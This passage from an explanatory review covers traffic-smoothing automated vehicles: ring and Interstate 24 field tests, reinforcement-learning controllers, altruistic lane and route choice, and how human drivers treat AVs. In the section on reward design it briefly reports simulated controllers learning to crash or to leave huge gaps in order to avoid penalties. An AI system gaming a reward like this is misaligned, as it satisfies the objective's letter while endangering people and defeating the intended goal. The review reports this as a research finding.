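| Software, own estimate of speed | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

Speed variation is the standard deviation across all the cars, and the fuel figures come from devices plugged into them. The number of cars on the ring is fixed, so throughput changes in proportion to average speed, and the last column can be read as travel time. The average lap time fell from about 41 seconds to 36 in the first experiment and rose from about 45 to 46 in the third.

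These percentages compare the period when the wave was present with the best period under control, which favours the controllers. In the first experiment, the observer raised the target speed in steps. At 6.5 metres per second the wave weakened but persisted, and at 7.5 it almost vanished. At 8 the car was faster than the traffic around it, so it had to brake and the wave returned. Averaged over all the steps, throughput was about 5% higher than during the wave. Throughput was higher still after the software was switched off (2,133 vehicles an hour, against 2,085 in the best controlled period), so part of the increase may have had another cause.

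The trained driver's success suggests that automation matters less than knowing the right speed. The only controller that had to determine this speed itself still smoothed traffic and saved fuel but did not shorten travel times.

A ring is also an easy place to damp waves, because nobody can change lanes and the smoothed traffic comes back around to the same car. But the test conditions were extreme in other ways. Ji and colleagues point out that the cars stayed below 30 mph and that the ring had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as on a real highway.

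### One car on Interstate 24

In November 2022, Hayat and colleagues tested their controller on a Toyota RAV4 in ordinary rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The car drove in the third of four lanes, and the 276 roadside cameras of the I-24 MOTION system recorded the path of every vehicle along 4.2 miles of the road. The controller could engage only above 20 mph, and it switched off when another vehicle cut in closely or traffic ahead braked very hard. If traffic was then too slow to re-engage it, the driver manually followed its commands, which a researcher in the passenger seat read from a computer.

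The published analysis covers a single stop-and-go wave. Speed variance was 19.6 m²/s² among cars up to 1,400 metres in front of the AV and 9.4 m²/s², or 52% lower, among those up to 400 metres behind it. The AV and the cars behind it drove at a steady speed through part of the wave, until the AV caught up with the slowest section and had to slow down. The wave passed through the whole stretch in the leftmost lane, which had no AV.

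Hayat and colleagues also state that variance was 50% lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind the AV. Their detailed figures contradict this.

| Stretch behind the AV | Speed variance compared with 1,400 m in front |
|---|---|
| First 200 m | −58% |
| First 400 m | −52% |
| First 600 m | −52% |
| First 800 m | −41% |
| First 1,000 m | −22% |
| First 1,200 m | −11% |
| First 1,400 m | +5% |

Oscillations reappeared after about 600 metres. Since each row includes the calm traffic close to the AV, the cars farthest back must have had a much rougher ride than those in front. The controller smoothed the traffic for perhaps 25 to 30 cars, if each took up 20 to 25 metres of road, but did not remove the wave permanently.

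The effect is also smaller than it first appears next to the ring results. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a 52% fall in variance is a 31% fall in standard deviation, the measure that Stern and colleagues used. On the ring, that measure fell by 50% to 81%. The road test also covered only one wave, which is too few to tell how often the controller would do as well. Nor is traffic ahead of the AV a reliable guide to what the traffic behind would have done without it, because a wave can grow or fade on its own as it travels.

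### A hundred cars on the same road

The RAV4 was part of a much larger experiment, the MegaVanderTest. CIRCLES, a consortium of universities working with Nissan, Toyota and General Motors, put 100 cars with modified cruise control on the highway. The cars drove from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022). Nearly all were Nissan Rogues. They drove in loops through the morning rush hour, with the controllers active only when the cars were heading towards Nashville.

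The organisers expected these cars to make up 1% to 3% of traffic, or one AV for every 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles. If one controller smooths the driving of about 25 to 30 cars behind it, as the single RAV4 may have done, its effect would nearly reach the next AV only if AVs made up about 3% of traffic.

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two layers. A central server estimated traffic speeds along the road and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. The server combined commercial traffic data with reports that the test cars sent every second. The commercial data gave average speeds for segments about half a mile long and arrived about three minutes late. A car at 8 metres per second travels more than 1.4 kilometres in that time, so the test cars' reports were needed to correct the speed estimates.

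The second layer was in the car. On the Rogues it could change only the two settings available to a driver, the maximum speed and the following gap (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds). It received data on whether there was a car within about 80 metres ahead, but not on how far away that car was. The factory cruise control still did the braking. This setup gave the researchers less control over the car, but it let them use nearly 100 ordinary vehicles and keep the manufacturer's safety functions.

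Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) trained the Rogues' controller with reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Their simulation, described in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, replays recorded drives on the same highway. A recorded car leads, the AV follows it, and simulated human drivers follow the AV.

Their early attempts show why the choice of reward matters. The first version penalized only the AV's own energy use and its hard acceleration or braking. The second also penalized gaps that were too short or too long. In simulation, the AVs learned either to crash, which avoided further penalties, or to leave very large gaps. Even when the AV saved fuel, the traffic as a whole did not. The third version counted the energy use of the AV and the 24 human-driven cars behind it. The crashes stopped, and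 miles per gallon rose by 20% for the whole group and 27% for the AV. This version also used the leader's earlier speeds and planned over a longer period, so the social term may not explain all of the improvement.

The AV benefited more than the cars it was helping. A car that smooths traffic in its own lane can save fuel for itself and the cars behind it, whereas altruistic routing makes the AV's own trip slower. Owners may therefore need less persuading to use smoothing than altruistic routing.

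The reward for the final version penalized hard acceleration, fuel use across the group, gaps outside a set range and departures from the server's target speed. It had no direct term for other people's travel time, which could be a serious problem in free-flowing traffic. There, one candidate cut simulated fuel use per mile by 25% to 29%, but did so by lowering average speed by 28% to 34%. Jang and colleagues kept that controller for speeds below 60 mph, where it did well, and used another at higher speeds.

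The next table shows how the resulting combination performed in simulation with 4% AVs, compared with all-human traffic. Where there are two figures, they come from two versions of the server's speed plan.

| Simulated traffic | Fuel per mile | Throughput | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go waves | −17.5% to −23.0% | +1.7% to +2.7% | −2.1% to −2.3% |
| Bottleneck | −2.9% | +14.7% | +9.2% |
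| Free flow | 0% to +0.2% | +1.5% to +1.6% | +0.3% to +0.4% |

In stop-and-go traffic, where the fuel savings were largest, a 20-minute trip would take nearly half a minute longer. That delay was acceptable under the rules Lee and colleagues used to choose a controller. In stop-and-go waves, the controller should save as much fuel as possible while leaving speed and throughput unchanged. At a bottleneck, it should increase throughput.

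The available fleet-wide figures from the road test are about energy. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, gives energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars. Ji and colleagues report that the learned controllers cut carbon dioxide by 12% to 16%, based on field data and an emission model. Neither figure measures travel time. Benjamin Seibold, a Temple mathematician who helped lead the project, said that the vehicles "will not eliminate congestion" but would make rides steadier and lower fuel use.

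Even the energy figures need careful interpretation, because researchers can't run the same rush hour both with and without the AVs. Traffic near a controlled car may differ from traffic elsewhere for reasons unrelated to the car, and traffic also changes from day to day. Waves on this road vary so much that Ji and colleagues estimate the possible saving at 2.5% on one day and over 17% on another.

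### How much fuel smoothing could save

Simulations show savings similar in size to those in the road test. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) simulated 200 vehicles following recorded drives from Interstate 24. With 4% AVs and lane changes allowed, miles per gallon rose by 15.4% on the drive with the most stop-and-go waves and by 6.1% on a mostly free-flowing drive. The paper describes the larger rise as a cut in energy use of over 15%, but it means about 13% less fuel per mile.

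The size of these savings depends partly on how the simulated humans drive. Lichtlé and colleagues chose settings that make simulated drivers amplify every disturbance at speeds below 18 metres per second (65 km/h). If real drivers amplify disturbances less, as they did in the Swedish track test, an AV has less to correct.

A different kind of controller needs no estimate of average speed. In *Traffic Smoothing Through Automated Vehicle Control with Optimal Parameter Selection*, Wang, Acedo Aguilar and Velez-Reyes (2025) add a term to the AV's normal acceleration:

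u = β·arctan(γ·s·Δv)

Here s is the gap, Δv is the leader's speed minus the AV's, and β and γ are constants. When Δv is small, the term is close to βγsΔv, so it makes the AV respond more strongly to the leader's speed, the same change that improves string stability in ordinary ACC without a longer gap. Because the arctangent levels off, the extra acceleration cannot exceed βπ/2, and Wang and colleagues use this limit to guarantee a minimum distance. They then choose the constants by calculation, whereas they relied on intuition for their earlier controller.

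In simulated lines of ten vehicles, the controller reduced speed oscillations by up to 46.8% but cut fuel use by at most 2.7%. On the ring, a similar reduction in speed variation came with a fuel saving of 22%. The measures differ somewhat, but much smoother traffic evidently does not always use much less fuel. The saving depends heavily on how severe the initial waves were.

Ji and colleagues estimate the most a car could cut its emissions by driving more smoothly, without assuming a particular controller. They took more than 500,000 journeys through Interstate 24's morning traffic in 2024, reconstructed from average speeds measured by the cameras. For each one, they calculated a smoother journey with the same start, end and travel time. The smoothed car could never get ahead of the original or fall more than a set distance behind it. They then estimated the emissions of both journeys with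 MOVES, the US Environmental Protection Agency's standard model.

With a maximum extra gap of 0.1 miles (about 160 metres), a petrol car's carbon dioxide emissions fell by an average of 9.8% to 14.1%, depending on the lane. Nitrogen oxides fell by 29% to 36%. Trucks' carbon dioxide emissions fell much more, by 26% to 32%, because it takes more energy to bring a heavy vehicle back up to speed.

An extra gap of only 0.02 miles, or 32 metres, still saved 6% to 11%. A gap this size is more practical than one of 160 metres because other drivers are less likely to enter it. The saving shrank in the worst traffic. It was smallest on a day when an incident had closed several lanes, causing slowdowns too long and deep for any reasonable gap to absorb.

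These figures are not forecasts for a real controller, because the calculation uses the whole journey, including slowdowns that a car on the road could not foresee. But it also leaves out any benefit to the cars behind the smoothed car. The results also depend on the emission model. Ji and colleagues list a 15% cut in carbon dioxide for the ring-road controller, estimated with MOVES, whereas the devices in Stern's cars recorded 22% to 43% less fuel use.

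### Why smoother traffic need not be faster

Ji and colleagues hold travel time fixed so that every saving comes from smoother driving. On a real road, too, smoother driving often leaves travel time unchanged. Suppose a driver joins a queue behind 190 other vehicles at a bottleneck that lets 1,900 through an hour. The wait is six minutes whether the queue moves steadily or stops and starts. Smoothing the queue saves fuel and reduces braking, but it saves time only if more vehicles get through the bottleneck each hour.

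A gap in front of an AV is harmless as long as it closes before the bottleneck. If a 160-metre gap reaches the bottleneck at 8 metres per second, no vehicle passes for 20 seconds, and about ten fewer vehicles get through. In the wave-heavy simulation of Lichtlé and colleagues, the AVs lowered throughput by 5%. A loss of that size at the bottleneck would add 19 seconds to the six-minute wait. It would also lengthen the queue by 95 vehicles every hour while traffic kept arriving at the same rate.

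By contrast, throughput rose by almost 15% in the bottleneck simulation from the MegaVanderTest. That simulation modeled the bottleneck as a stretch of road whose speed limit fell as more vehicles crowded into it, so any controller that spread vehicles out before they arrived would raise the limit and therefore the flow. Even spacing may also increase flow in real merging areas, but the size of the gain depends on how closely the speed limit rule matches them.

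When Lichtlé and colleagues let simulated drivers change lanes into the gaps ahead of the AV, throughput recovered somewhat because the drivers filled the empty road, but they also used up the buffer the AV needed for the next wave. On the drive with the most waves, the improvement in miles per gallon fell from 20.0% to 15.4%, and on another drive it fell from 17.1% to 8.4%.

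## Merging, lane changes and human drivers' reactions

At ramps and lane drops, many drivers have to change lanes, so an AV can affect traffic by choosing its lane, making room or slowing down early. How much this helps depends partly on how nearby human drivers respond.

### Why merges lose capacity

Where three lanes become two, the road can carry at most two lanes' worth of traffic, and it usually carries less once a queue forms. Engineers call this loss the capacity drop. Lane changes at low speed are one cause. Suppose a car enters a lane at 10 metres per second while traffic there moves at 25, then accelerates at 1 metre per second squared. By the time it reaches 25 metres per second, the gap ahead has grown by about 112 metres, enough for two more vehicles.

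*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) cites capacity losses of 3% to 20% at congested weaving ramps, where an off-ramp follows so closely after an on-ramp that entering and exiting drivers cross paths. If a bottleneck can carry 3,800 vehicles an hour before a queue forms and 10% fewer afterwards, the queue grows by 380 vehicles an hour while 3,800 keep arriving.

A socially aware AV can change lanes before the ramp to leave space for entering cars. It can also slow slightly beside the ramp to open a gap, or slow down well upstream so that fewer vehicles reach the bottleneck at once. Each of these usually delays the AV, so its software needs a rule for how much delay to accept.

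### How an AV weighs other people's delay

The simplest rule, which socially aware routing also uses, adds β times marginal cost to a vehicle's own delay. In *Exploring the Potential of Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Autonomy Transportation Systems* (Li, 2023), β is the "altruism level" of AVs choosing a lane near an on-ramp.

Wang and her co-authors take the weight from social value orientation, a psychological scale for how much people care about their own and others' outcomes. Psychologists typically measure it by asking people to divide money between themselves and someone else, and express the result as an angle θ. At 0° a person cares only about their own outcome, and at 90° only about the collective one. A negative angle describes a competitive person, who would give something up to leave others worse off. Applied to lane choice, the cost that a vehicle minimizes is

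cos θ × own delay + sin θ × added delay to everyone, itself included

The AV's own delay appears in both terms, so its total weight is sin θ + cos θ. Dividing by this weight gives β = sin θ / (sin θ + cos θ), which is 0.5 at 45°, 0.63 at 60° and 1 at 90°. An AV at 45° therefore counts a minute of someone else's delay as half a minute of its own.

The scale also lets a model include different types of human driver, such as those who make room for others and those who speed up to close the gap. But a person's choices about money in a laboratory may not predict how they merge. Engineers can set an AV's angle to any value.

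### Choosing a lane at a weaving ramp

Wang and colleagues model a highway with an outer lane next to the ramps and an inner lane. Entering and exiting drivers have no choice of lane, and through drivers already in the inner lane have no reason to move. The only vehicles that choose are through vehicles in the outer lane, which can stay among the merging cars or move to the inner lane.

In the model, each option becomes less attractive as traffic in that lane and the number of conflicting lane changes increase. To set the model's coefficients, the researchers ran 415 traffic simulations with 1,400 vehicles an hour, including 800 through vehicles in the outer lane. In further simulations of the same ramp, the model's prediction of the share that stays was off by 1% to 1.6% on average. The error reached 11% when they changed the speed limits without recalibrating. They did not test the model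 on real traffic, and they say it suits flowing traffic better than queues.

The following example uses their coefficients. Of the neighbouring traffic, 30% is entering, 20% is exiting from the inner lane and 50% is travelling straight on in the inner lane. If x is the share of outer-lane through vehicles that stay, the costs in the model's units are

staying: 1.76x + 0.53

moving: 3.50(1 − x) + 0.50

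If all drivers are human and selfish, they settle where the two costs are equal, at x = 66%. This is a user equilibrium in lane choice rather than route choice. Total cost, which also counts the entering, exiting and inner-lane vehicles, is lowest at x = 73%. Too many drivers move over because they ignore the trouble they cause in the inner lane.

Fully altruistic AVs now replace some of the through vehicles in the outer lane. A central controller anticipates how the human drivers will respond and assigns the AVs to stay in that lane. This makes the lane busier, so human drivers leave it until the two costs are equal again. With 30% AVs, 36% of the through vehicles are human-driven and stay, while 34% are human-driven and move. The total that stays is still 66%, so nobody's delay has changed.

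The AVs start to reduce total cost only when their share reaches 66%, because at that point no human drivers remain in the outer lane to offset them. Total cost then falls until the AV share reaches 73%, and more AVs bring no further improvement. Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever selfish drivers move over too often. The two thresholds are the shares of vehicles that do not move over at the user equilibrium and at the optimum, respectively. In their own numerical example, the thresholds are about 60% and 70%.

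These percentages refer only to through vehicles in the outer lane. Unless AVs are concentrated in that lane, their share of all traffic would have to be about as high.

The calibrated formulas also show how small the benefit is and who receives it.

| Vehicles | Cost at up to 66% AVs | Cost at 73% AVs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVs that stay in the outer lane | 1.69 | 1.81 | +7% |
| Human drivers who move over | 1.69 | 1.45 | −14% |
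| Through vehicles already in the inner lane | 1.48 | 1.28 | −13% |
| Entering vehicles | 1.69 | 1.81 | +7% |
| Exiting vehicles | 1.90 | 1.97 | +4% |
| Total, weighted by flow | 3.31 | 3.29 | −0.7% |

The total falls by less than 1%, but individual groups gain or lose much more. Entering drivers, whom a courteous driver would normally try to help, are worse off because the outer lane is fuller. Above 73%, the controller can send some AVs to the faster inner lane, so the average cost to AVs starts to fall.

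### When courtesy means moving over

At Li's on-ramp, which has no off-ramp beside it, the considerate choice is instead to move to the inner lane early. Cars entering the highway conflict strongly with those in the outer lane, where selfish drivers stay too often. With Li's coefficients for a case where 37% of the neighbouring traffic comes from the ramp, altruistic AVs have no effect below a share of 54% and reach the optimum at 60%. The total saving is about 0.9%.

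The two results suggest that an AV cannot follow one fixed rule of courtesy at every ramp. However, part of the difference may come from calibration, since Li used a different simulator and traffic of around 3,500 vehicles an hour.

The AVs do not have to be fully altruistic. From Li's equations, if there are enough of them, the fraction of the possible saving that they achieve is

1 − [(1 − β)/(1 + β)]²

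This comes to 33% for a β of 0.1, 64% for 0.25 and 89% for 0.5. The first bit of altruism helps most because total cost is nearly flat close to the optimum. The same formula applies to the weaving-ramp model, where Wang and colleagues also found that the improvement from partly altruistic AVs levelled off short of the best result. They consider the remaining gap a reason for stronger coordination or regulation, but with a β of 0.5 it would be about a tenth of a saving of less than 1%.

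Mixing several types of AV and human driver raises the thresholds. In a second example, when all the AVs were alike and all the human drivers were selfish, costs started to fall at about 65% AVs and levelled off at 70%. With a mixture of types, they started to fall at 75% and levelled off at 80%. In a simulation with AVs set to angles of 36°, 45°, 60° and 90°, total cost fell in steps as the share of AVs rose. It stayed flat between steps because one type of vehicle adjusted its lane choice and cancelled the effect of the added AVs.

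AVs may also misjudge the delay they cause. Li calculates the altruism level, β, that limits the damage in the worst case. For the calibrated on-ramp, the best β is 0.5 if the estimate can be anywhere from one to four times the true delay. An AV that tends to overestimate the delay it causes others should give that estimate less weight.

### Holding back before a lane drop

Far fewer AVs may be enough to help when they control their speed instead of choosing lanes. In *A Multi-Agent Rollout Approach for Highway Bottleneck Decongestion in Mixed Autonomy*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated a stretch of the Shenhai Highway in Shanghai where three lanes become two. Over the last kilometre, software controlled only the AVs' acceleration and braking. Each AV had data on its own speed, its distance from the end of the bottleneck and the number of vehicles in each lane ahead and behind, which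 roadside cameras counted.

The AVs learned through multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains many software agents together. The reward was based on the average speed of all vehicles in the controlled stretch, so an AV could increase its reward by slowing down if that let others through. Training changed one AV's driving rule at a time and kept the others fixed, which avoids the instability that arises when many agents change at once. In one example, an AV approaching the bottleneck slowed early because another AV was already there, while a third sped up because its lane was clear.

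In a two-hour simulation with 10% AVs and traffic that varied between 0 and 4,000 vehicles an hour, the average travel time fell by 9.4%, from 169 to 153 seconds. Two other learning methods reduced it by 6.4% and 8.3%, so most of the saving does not depend on the new algorithm. In a 700-second simulation of a traffic jam with only six AVs, travel time fell by 45%, from 563 to 309 seconds, but the simulation was too short to show whether the benefit would last through a rush hour.

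The AVs made the most difference when more than 2,000 vehicles an hour arrived. Liu and colleagues also varied the share of AVs and found that travel times began to level off beyond about 10%. A few AVs may be enough because each one also slows the cars behind it. But at the ramps, human drivers could cancel an AV's choice by picking the other lane. The researchers left lane changing for later work, so the result does not show how well a few AVs could slow traffic if drivers went around them.

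An earlier design, from *Autonomous Vehicles as Local Traffic Optimizers* (Bhatia, Ivanchev and colleagues, 2020), gives each AV the simpler task of aiming for the midpoint between the car ahead and the car behind. The software raises the desired headway towards 2.5 seconds when the AV is too far forward and lowers it towards 0.5 seconds when it is too far back. A second version also takes into account how closely packed several vehicles are ahead and behind.

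In one simulation, half the vehicles on a 50 km single-lane road were AVs. Compared with all-human traffic, crashes fell by 70% to 80% and throughput more than doubled, but ordinary AVs without social concern also brought much of this improvement. The simulated human drivers reacted late and misjudged distances, while every AV had perfect perception and reacted instantly. The two socially aware versions did somewhat better than ordinary AVs, although the paper is inconsistent about which of the two gave the highest throughput. With the first version, the AVs braked and accelerated more so that human drivers could brake and accelerate less. The road had no merges, so the simulation tested the even spacing that would help at a ramp, but not merging itself.

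### How people drive around AVs

In most of these models, human drivers treat an AV like any other car. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) tested this assumption with recordings made by Waymo's cars. It found 706 cases of a human driver cutting in ahead of the Waymo vehicle and 3,172 of a driver cutting in ahead of another human-driven vehicle within 75 metres of it. Both groups come from the same set of 25,906 short recordings, which reduces the risk of comparing different roads or times of day, but the individual cut-ins are not matched in pairs.

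| Measure | Ahead of a Waymo vehicle | Ahead of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The gap is the distance between the back of the car cutting in and the front of the vehicle behind, measured as the car crosses into the lane. In the speed-matched comparison, which covers vehicles cut off at 40 to 65 km/h, the difference is 1.74 metres, or about an eighth of a second of driving. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the variation between individual cut-ins.

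Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car that they expect to give way, or they may have learned that it brakes reliably and so judge a shorter gap to be safe. To support the first explanation, the researchers cite the larger speed difference when cars cut in ahead of the AV, with a median of 6.9 km/h against 3.8. But the paper defines a positive difference as the car cutting in being faster than the one behind, so the gap was growing, which makes a short gap less dangerous. Gaps under 5 metres were also rare, which fits the second explanation better than reckless exploitation.

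The AV may partly cause the difference, since it keeps more space ahead and gives drivers different gaps to choose from. The counts also don't show whether drivers cut in front of AVs more often, because each recording has one Waymo vehicle and many human-driven ones.

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) examined 7,636 lane changes from the same Waymo dataset. An algorithm sorted the drivers into two groups, which the researchers labelled cooperative and uncooperative. Cooperative lane changers moved over more gently and did not gain speed, and cooperative followers slowed to make room. By this measure, 69.0% of AVs changing lanes were cooperative, compared with 57.9% of human drivers. Among followers, 33.1% of AVs and 26.1% of human drivers were cooperative.

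In their counts, human drivers moving in ahead of an AV were cooperative in 61% of cases, compared with 57% ahead of another human. When an AV moved in ahead of them, 32% made room, compared with 25% when the other driver was human. These raw figures are not adjusted for speed or road type, but they give no sign that people are generally rougher with AVs. They can also be consistent with the shorter cut-in gaps, since a driver may enter a small gap gently.

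The recordings cover only completed lane changes, so they leave out drivers who gave up because nobody let them in. Chung and colleagues present the study mainly as a method, because of doubts about the accuracy of the Waymo data.

Field evidence on following distance is more consistent. In a 2019 experiment, Rahmati and colleagues found that people followed an AV more closely than a human-driven car. Later analyses of ordinary traffic, using recordings from Waymo and from Lyft's former AV program, also found shorter headways behind AVs. In a 2022 field test with 18 people, Soni and colleagues found that participants accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways around an AV, although other aspects of how they followed it did not change significantly.

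Drivers' reactions seem to depend on whether they recognize an AV. In a 2020 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, drivers behaved differently behind an AV only when they could see that it was one. Following AVs more closely could help traffic. In the earlier headway example, if people followed AVs at 1.3 seconds instead of 1.5, more than half of the capacity loss at 20% AVs would disappear, but they would have less time to react when the AV brakes.

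### The argument that courtesy invites exploitation

Adam Millard-Ball, then a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used game theory to argue that caution puts an AV at a disadvantage. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he compares a pedestrian meeting a car at a crosswalk without a signal to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually let cars pass even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. Pedestrians who know that the car will stop no longer have a reason to wait.

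The same reasoning applies to a driver deciding whether to cut in. Going first pays if

time saved > q × cost of a conflict

where q is the chance that the other vehicle does not give way. With an ordinary driver, even a small q can be enough to make someone wait. With a car that always gives way, q is zero, so going first pays even if it saves only a second. Millard-Ball himself extends the argument to drivers, writing of "a rational response by pedestrians and other road users" in a passage quoted by The Drive's *How Pedestrians Will Destroy the Autonomous Car*. According to UC Santa Cruz, he concluded that this disadvantage would slow AVs in urban traffic and could hold back their adoption.

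One reply is that people must first recognize an AV to take advantage of it. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's own point that, while AVs are rare, people may wait because they cannot tell who or what is driving. It also mentions Volvo's plan not to mark its self-driving cars. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this reply, but this uncertainty protects AVs less as they spread. If AVs look like other cars, a stranger faces a human driver 95% of the time when AVs make up 5% of traffic, but only 20% of the time when they make up 80%. Hiding a robotaxi's sensors may also be difficult, and its driving style could identify it.

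A different remedy is for AVs to yield selectively. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether AVs should vary their behaviour somewhat, as long as they still avoid collisions. An AV cannot credibly threaten to hit someone, but it can decline to open a gap as long as declining is safe. It could let in one car from a ramp and then close up to its normal following distance, as drivers do when two lanes merge in turn. A driver who tried to push in might then have to wait, but the AV would still brake for anyone who had already entered its lane.

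The argument also assumes that people take every advantage they can. Chung and colleagues estimated from drivers' behaviour how much lane changers and followers each gained by cooperating. Only about 4% of lane changes were social dilemmas for the lane changer, meaning that cooperation was better for both sides but greed or the fear of being exploited discouraged it. The figure for followers was 11%. When the researchers simulated repeated encounters, cooperation increased overall whether AVs made up 20%, 50% or 80% of traffic. This is weak evidence about the long run, because the estimated gains come from drivers who had met few AVs, and the simulation assumes that AVs treat each other exactly as they treat humans.

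### What exploitation would do to the modelled gains

In the ramp model, human drivers already exploit altruistic AVs in one way, by taking whichever lane the AVs have made faster. This is why total cost stays flat until AVs make up more than half of the through traffic. The drivers need not intend to exploit anyone. In Li's example, a driver who had planned to change lanes stays because an altruistic vehicle ahead has just moved over and left room.

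Further exploitation could easily cancel the remaining gain. In the weaving-ramp example with 73% AVs, the entire saving would disappear if extra cut-ins raised the cost to the AVs in the outer lane by 1.8%. At Li's on-ramp, the saving would disappear if the cost to the AVs that move over rose by 2.2%. The models ignore small amounts of braking and hesitation that could matter at this scale.

The travel-time saving at the Shanghai lane drop is larger, at 9.4%, so it could shrink more before disappearing. When Lichtlé and colleagues let simulated drivers change lanes around traffic-smoothing AVs, the improvement in fuel economy fell by about a quarter on one drive and by half on another. If the travel-time saving shrank by the same proportions, it would be between 4.6% and 7.3%. This is only a rough guide, since fuel and travel time respond differently, but it suggests that some benefit could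 survive ordinary lane changing. Drivers who deliberately sought out AVs to overtake could reduce it further.

Exploitation also shifts delay between people even when the total stays the same. In a queue where each lane moves at 1,900 vehicles an hour, a car that cuts in ahead of an AV delays the AV and everyone behind it in that lane, including human drivers, by about 1.9 seconds. Drivers who were behind the car in its old lane gain the same amount of time. Twenty cut-ins would delay the AV's passengers by 38 seconds.

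## Routing theory: when altruistic vehicles help and when they do not

Human drivers can cancel the effect of an AV's lane choice at a ramp by taking the space it leaves, and they can do the same with its choice of route. Theorists treat route choice as a game in which human drivers minimize their own travel time and altruistic AVs minimize everyone's total travel time. Most of the results are mathematical and come from small invented networks, where an "AV" is just a share of the traffic that follows a different routing rule.

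### Two roads

Suppose two roads join the same two places. The narrow road is very quick when empty but congests fast. A trip takes 2x on the narrow road and 1 + x on the wide road, where x is the share of all traffic on the road taken. If one unit of time is 15 minutes, the wide road takes 15 minutes when empty.

At the user equilibrium, where no driver can save time by switching roads alone, two thirds of drivers use the narrow road and every trip takes 1.33, or 20 minutes. The system optimum, which has the lowest total travel time, splits traffic evenly between the two roads. The narrow road then takes 1.0 and the wide road 1.5, so the average is 1.25, about 6% less than at the user equilibrium.

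An altruistic AV compares the social cost of the two roads, which is its own travel time plus the delay it causes others. This cost is 4x on the narrow road and 1 + 2x on the wide one. At the user equilibrium, the costs are 2.67 and 1.67, so the AV takes the wide road. Other AVs do the same until half the traffic is on the wide road.

| Share of altruistic AVs | Traffic on narrow road | Human drivers' time | AVs' average time | Average for all |
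|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 1.33 | – | 1.33 |
| 33% | 67% | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 50% | – | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The AVs change nothing until their share exceeds one third. Whenever one leaves the narrow road, that road becomes slightly faster and a human driver moves over from the wide road to take its place. At one third, no human drivers remain on the wide road to move over. Each further AV then lowers the average, which reaches 1.25 at a share of one half. Beyond that, the split is already optimal and additional AVs stay on the narrow road.

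At an AV share of 50%, human drivers save a quarter of their original travel time, while AV passengers travel 12.5% longer than before. An AV passenger could cut the trip from 1.5 to 1.0 by switching to the narrow road. As the share rises further, some AVs can use the faster road, and above 75% AV passengers have shorter trips on average than before there were any AVs.

As at the weaving ramp, the threshold is the share of drivers who already take the AVs' route at the user equilibrium, and the saturation point is the share who take it at the optimum. In the earlier example with a 25-minute bypass, no human driver used the bypass at the user equilibrium, so the threshold was zero and even the first AV helped. A small fleet can therefore improve traffic by taking a route that human drivers avoid, but not by taking one they already use.

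Partial altruism works as well here as at Li's on-ramp. With a β of 0.5, the threshold stays at one third, but the AVs stop switching to the wide road once it carries 44% of traffic. This again achieves 89% of the possible saving, and the AVs' trips are 8% longer than before instead of 12.5%.

### Conditions for helping, harming and changing nothing

*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) extends the game from two roads to general networks. In its model, AVs are fully altruistic and take up as much road as other cars, and the travel time on each road depends only on the total traffic there.

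An altruistic AV's objective is a network-wide total, but the AV behaves like a driver who picks the route with the lowest social cost. The game is therefore a standard traffic problem with two classes of driver. An equilibrium always exists if travel times rise smoothly with traffic or stay constant. Earlier proofs also required travel times to be convex, meaning that each added vehicle slows a road at least as much as the one before.

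Yi and Wei prove uniqueness only for travel times of the form kfⁿ + b, where f is the traffic on the road, b is the travel time when the road is empty, and the exponent n is the same for every road. The total traffic on each road and the total travel time are then unique, but the mix of AVs and human drivers on each road may not be. For example, if two roads are identical, any mix is an equilibrium as long as the total traffic splits evenly between them.

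Total travel time cannot rise if no route carries more human drivers than it did before the AVs arrived. In that case, AVs have replaced human drivers without pushing others onto worse routes. Yi and Wei prove that this condition always holds for parallel roads, of which the two-road example is the simplest case, and for several sets of parallel roads joined end to end.

Altruism has no effect if every route takes equally long when empty. Under the standard road curve described earlier, the delay a driver adds for others is n times the driver's own delay, so an altruist ranks routes differently from a selfish driver only if the routes' empty travel times differ. If the wide road in the example took x instead of 1 + x, a third of selfish drivers would take the narrow road, which is also the optimal share.

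Altruism can also increase total travel time. Yi and Wei show this with a network that has two junctions, A and B, between the start and the finish. Drivers can go through A, through B, through A and then B, or along a long direct road that avoids both. When all drivers are human, the paper's formulas give an average travel time of 13.89, and nobody uses the direct road, which takes 18.3 even when empty.

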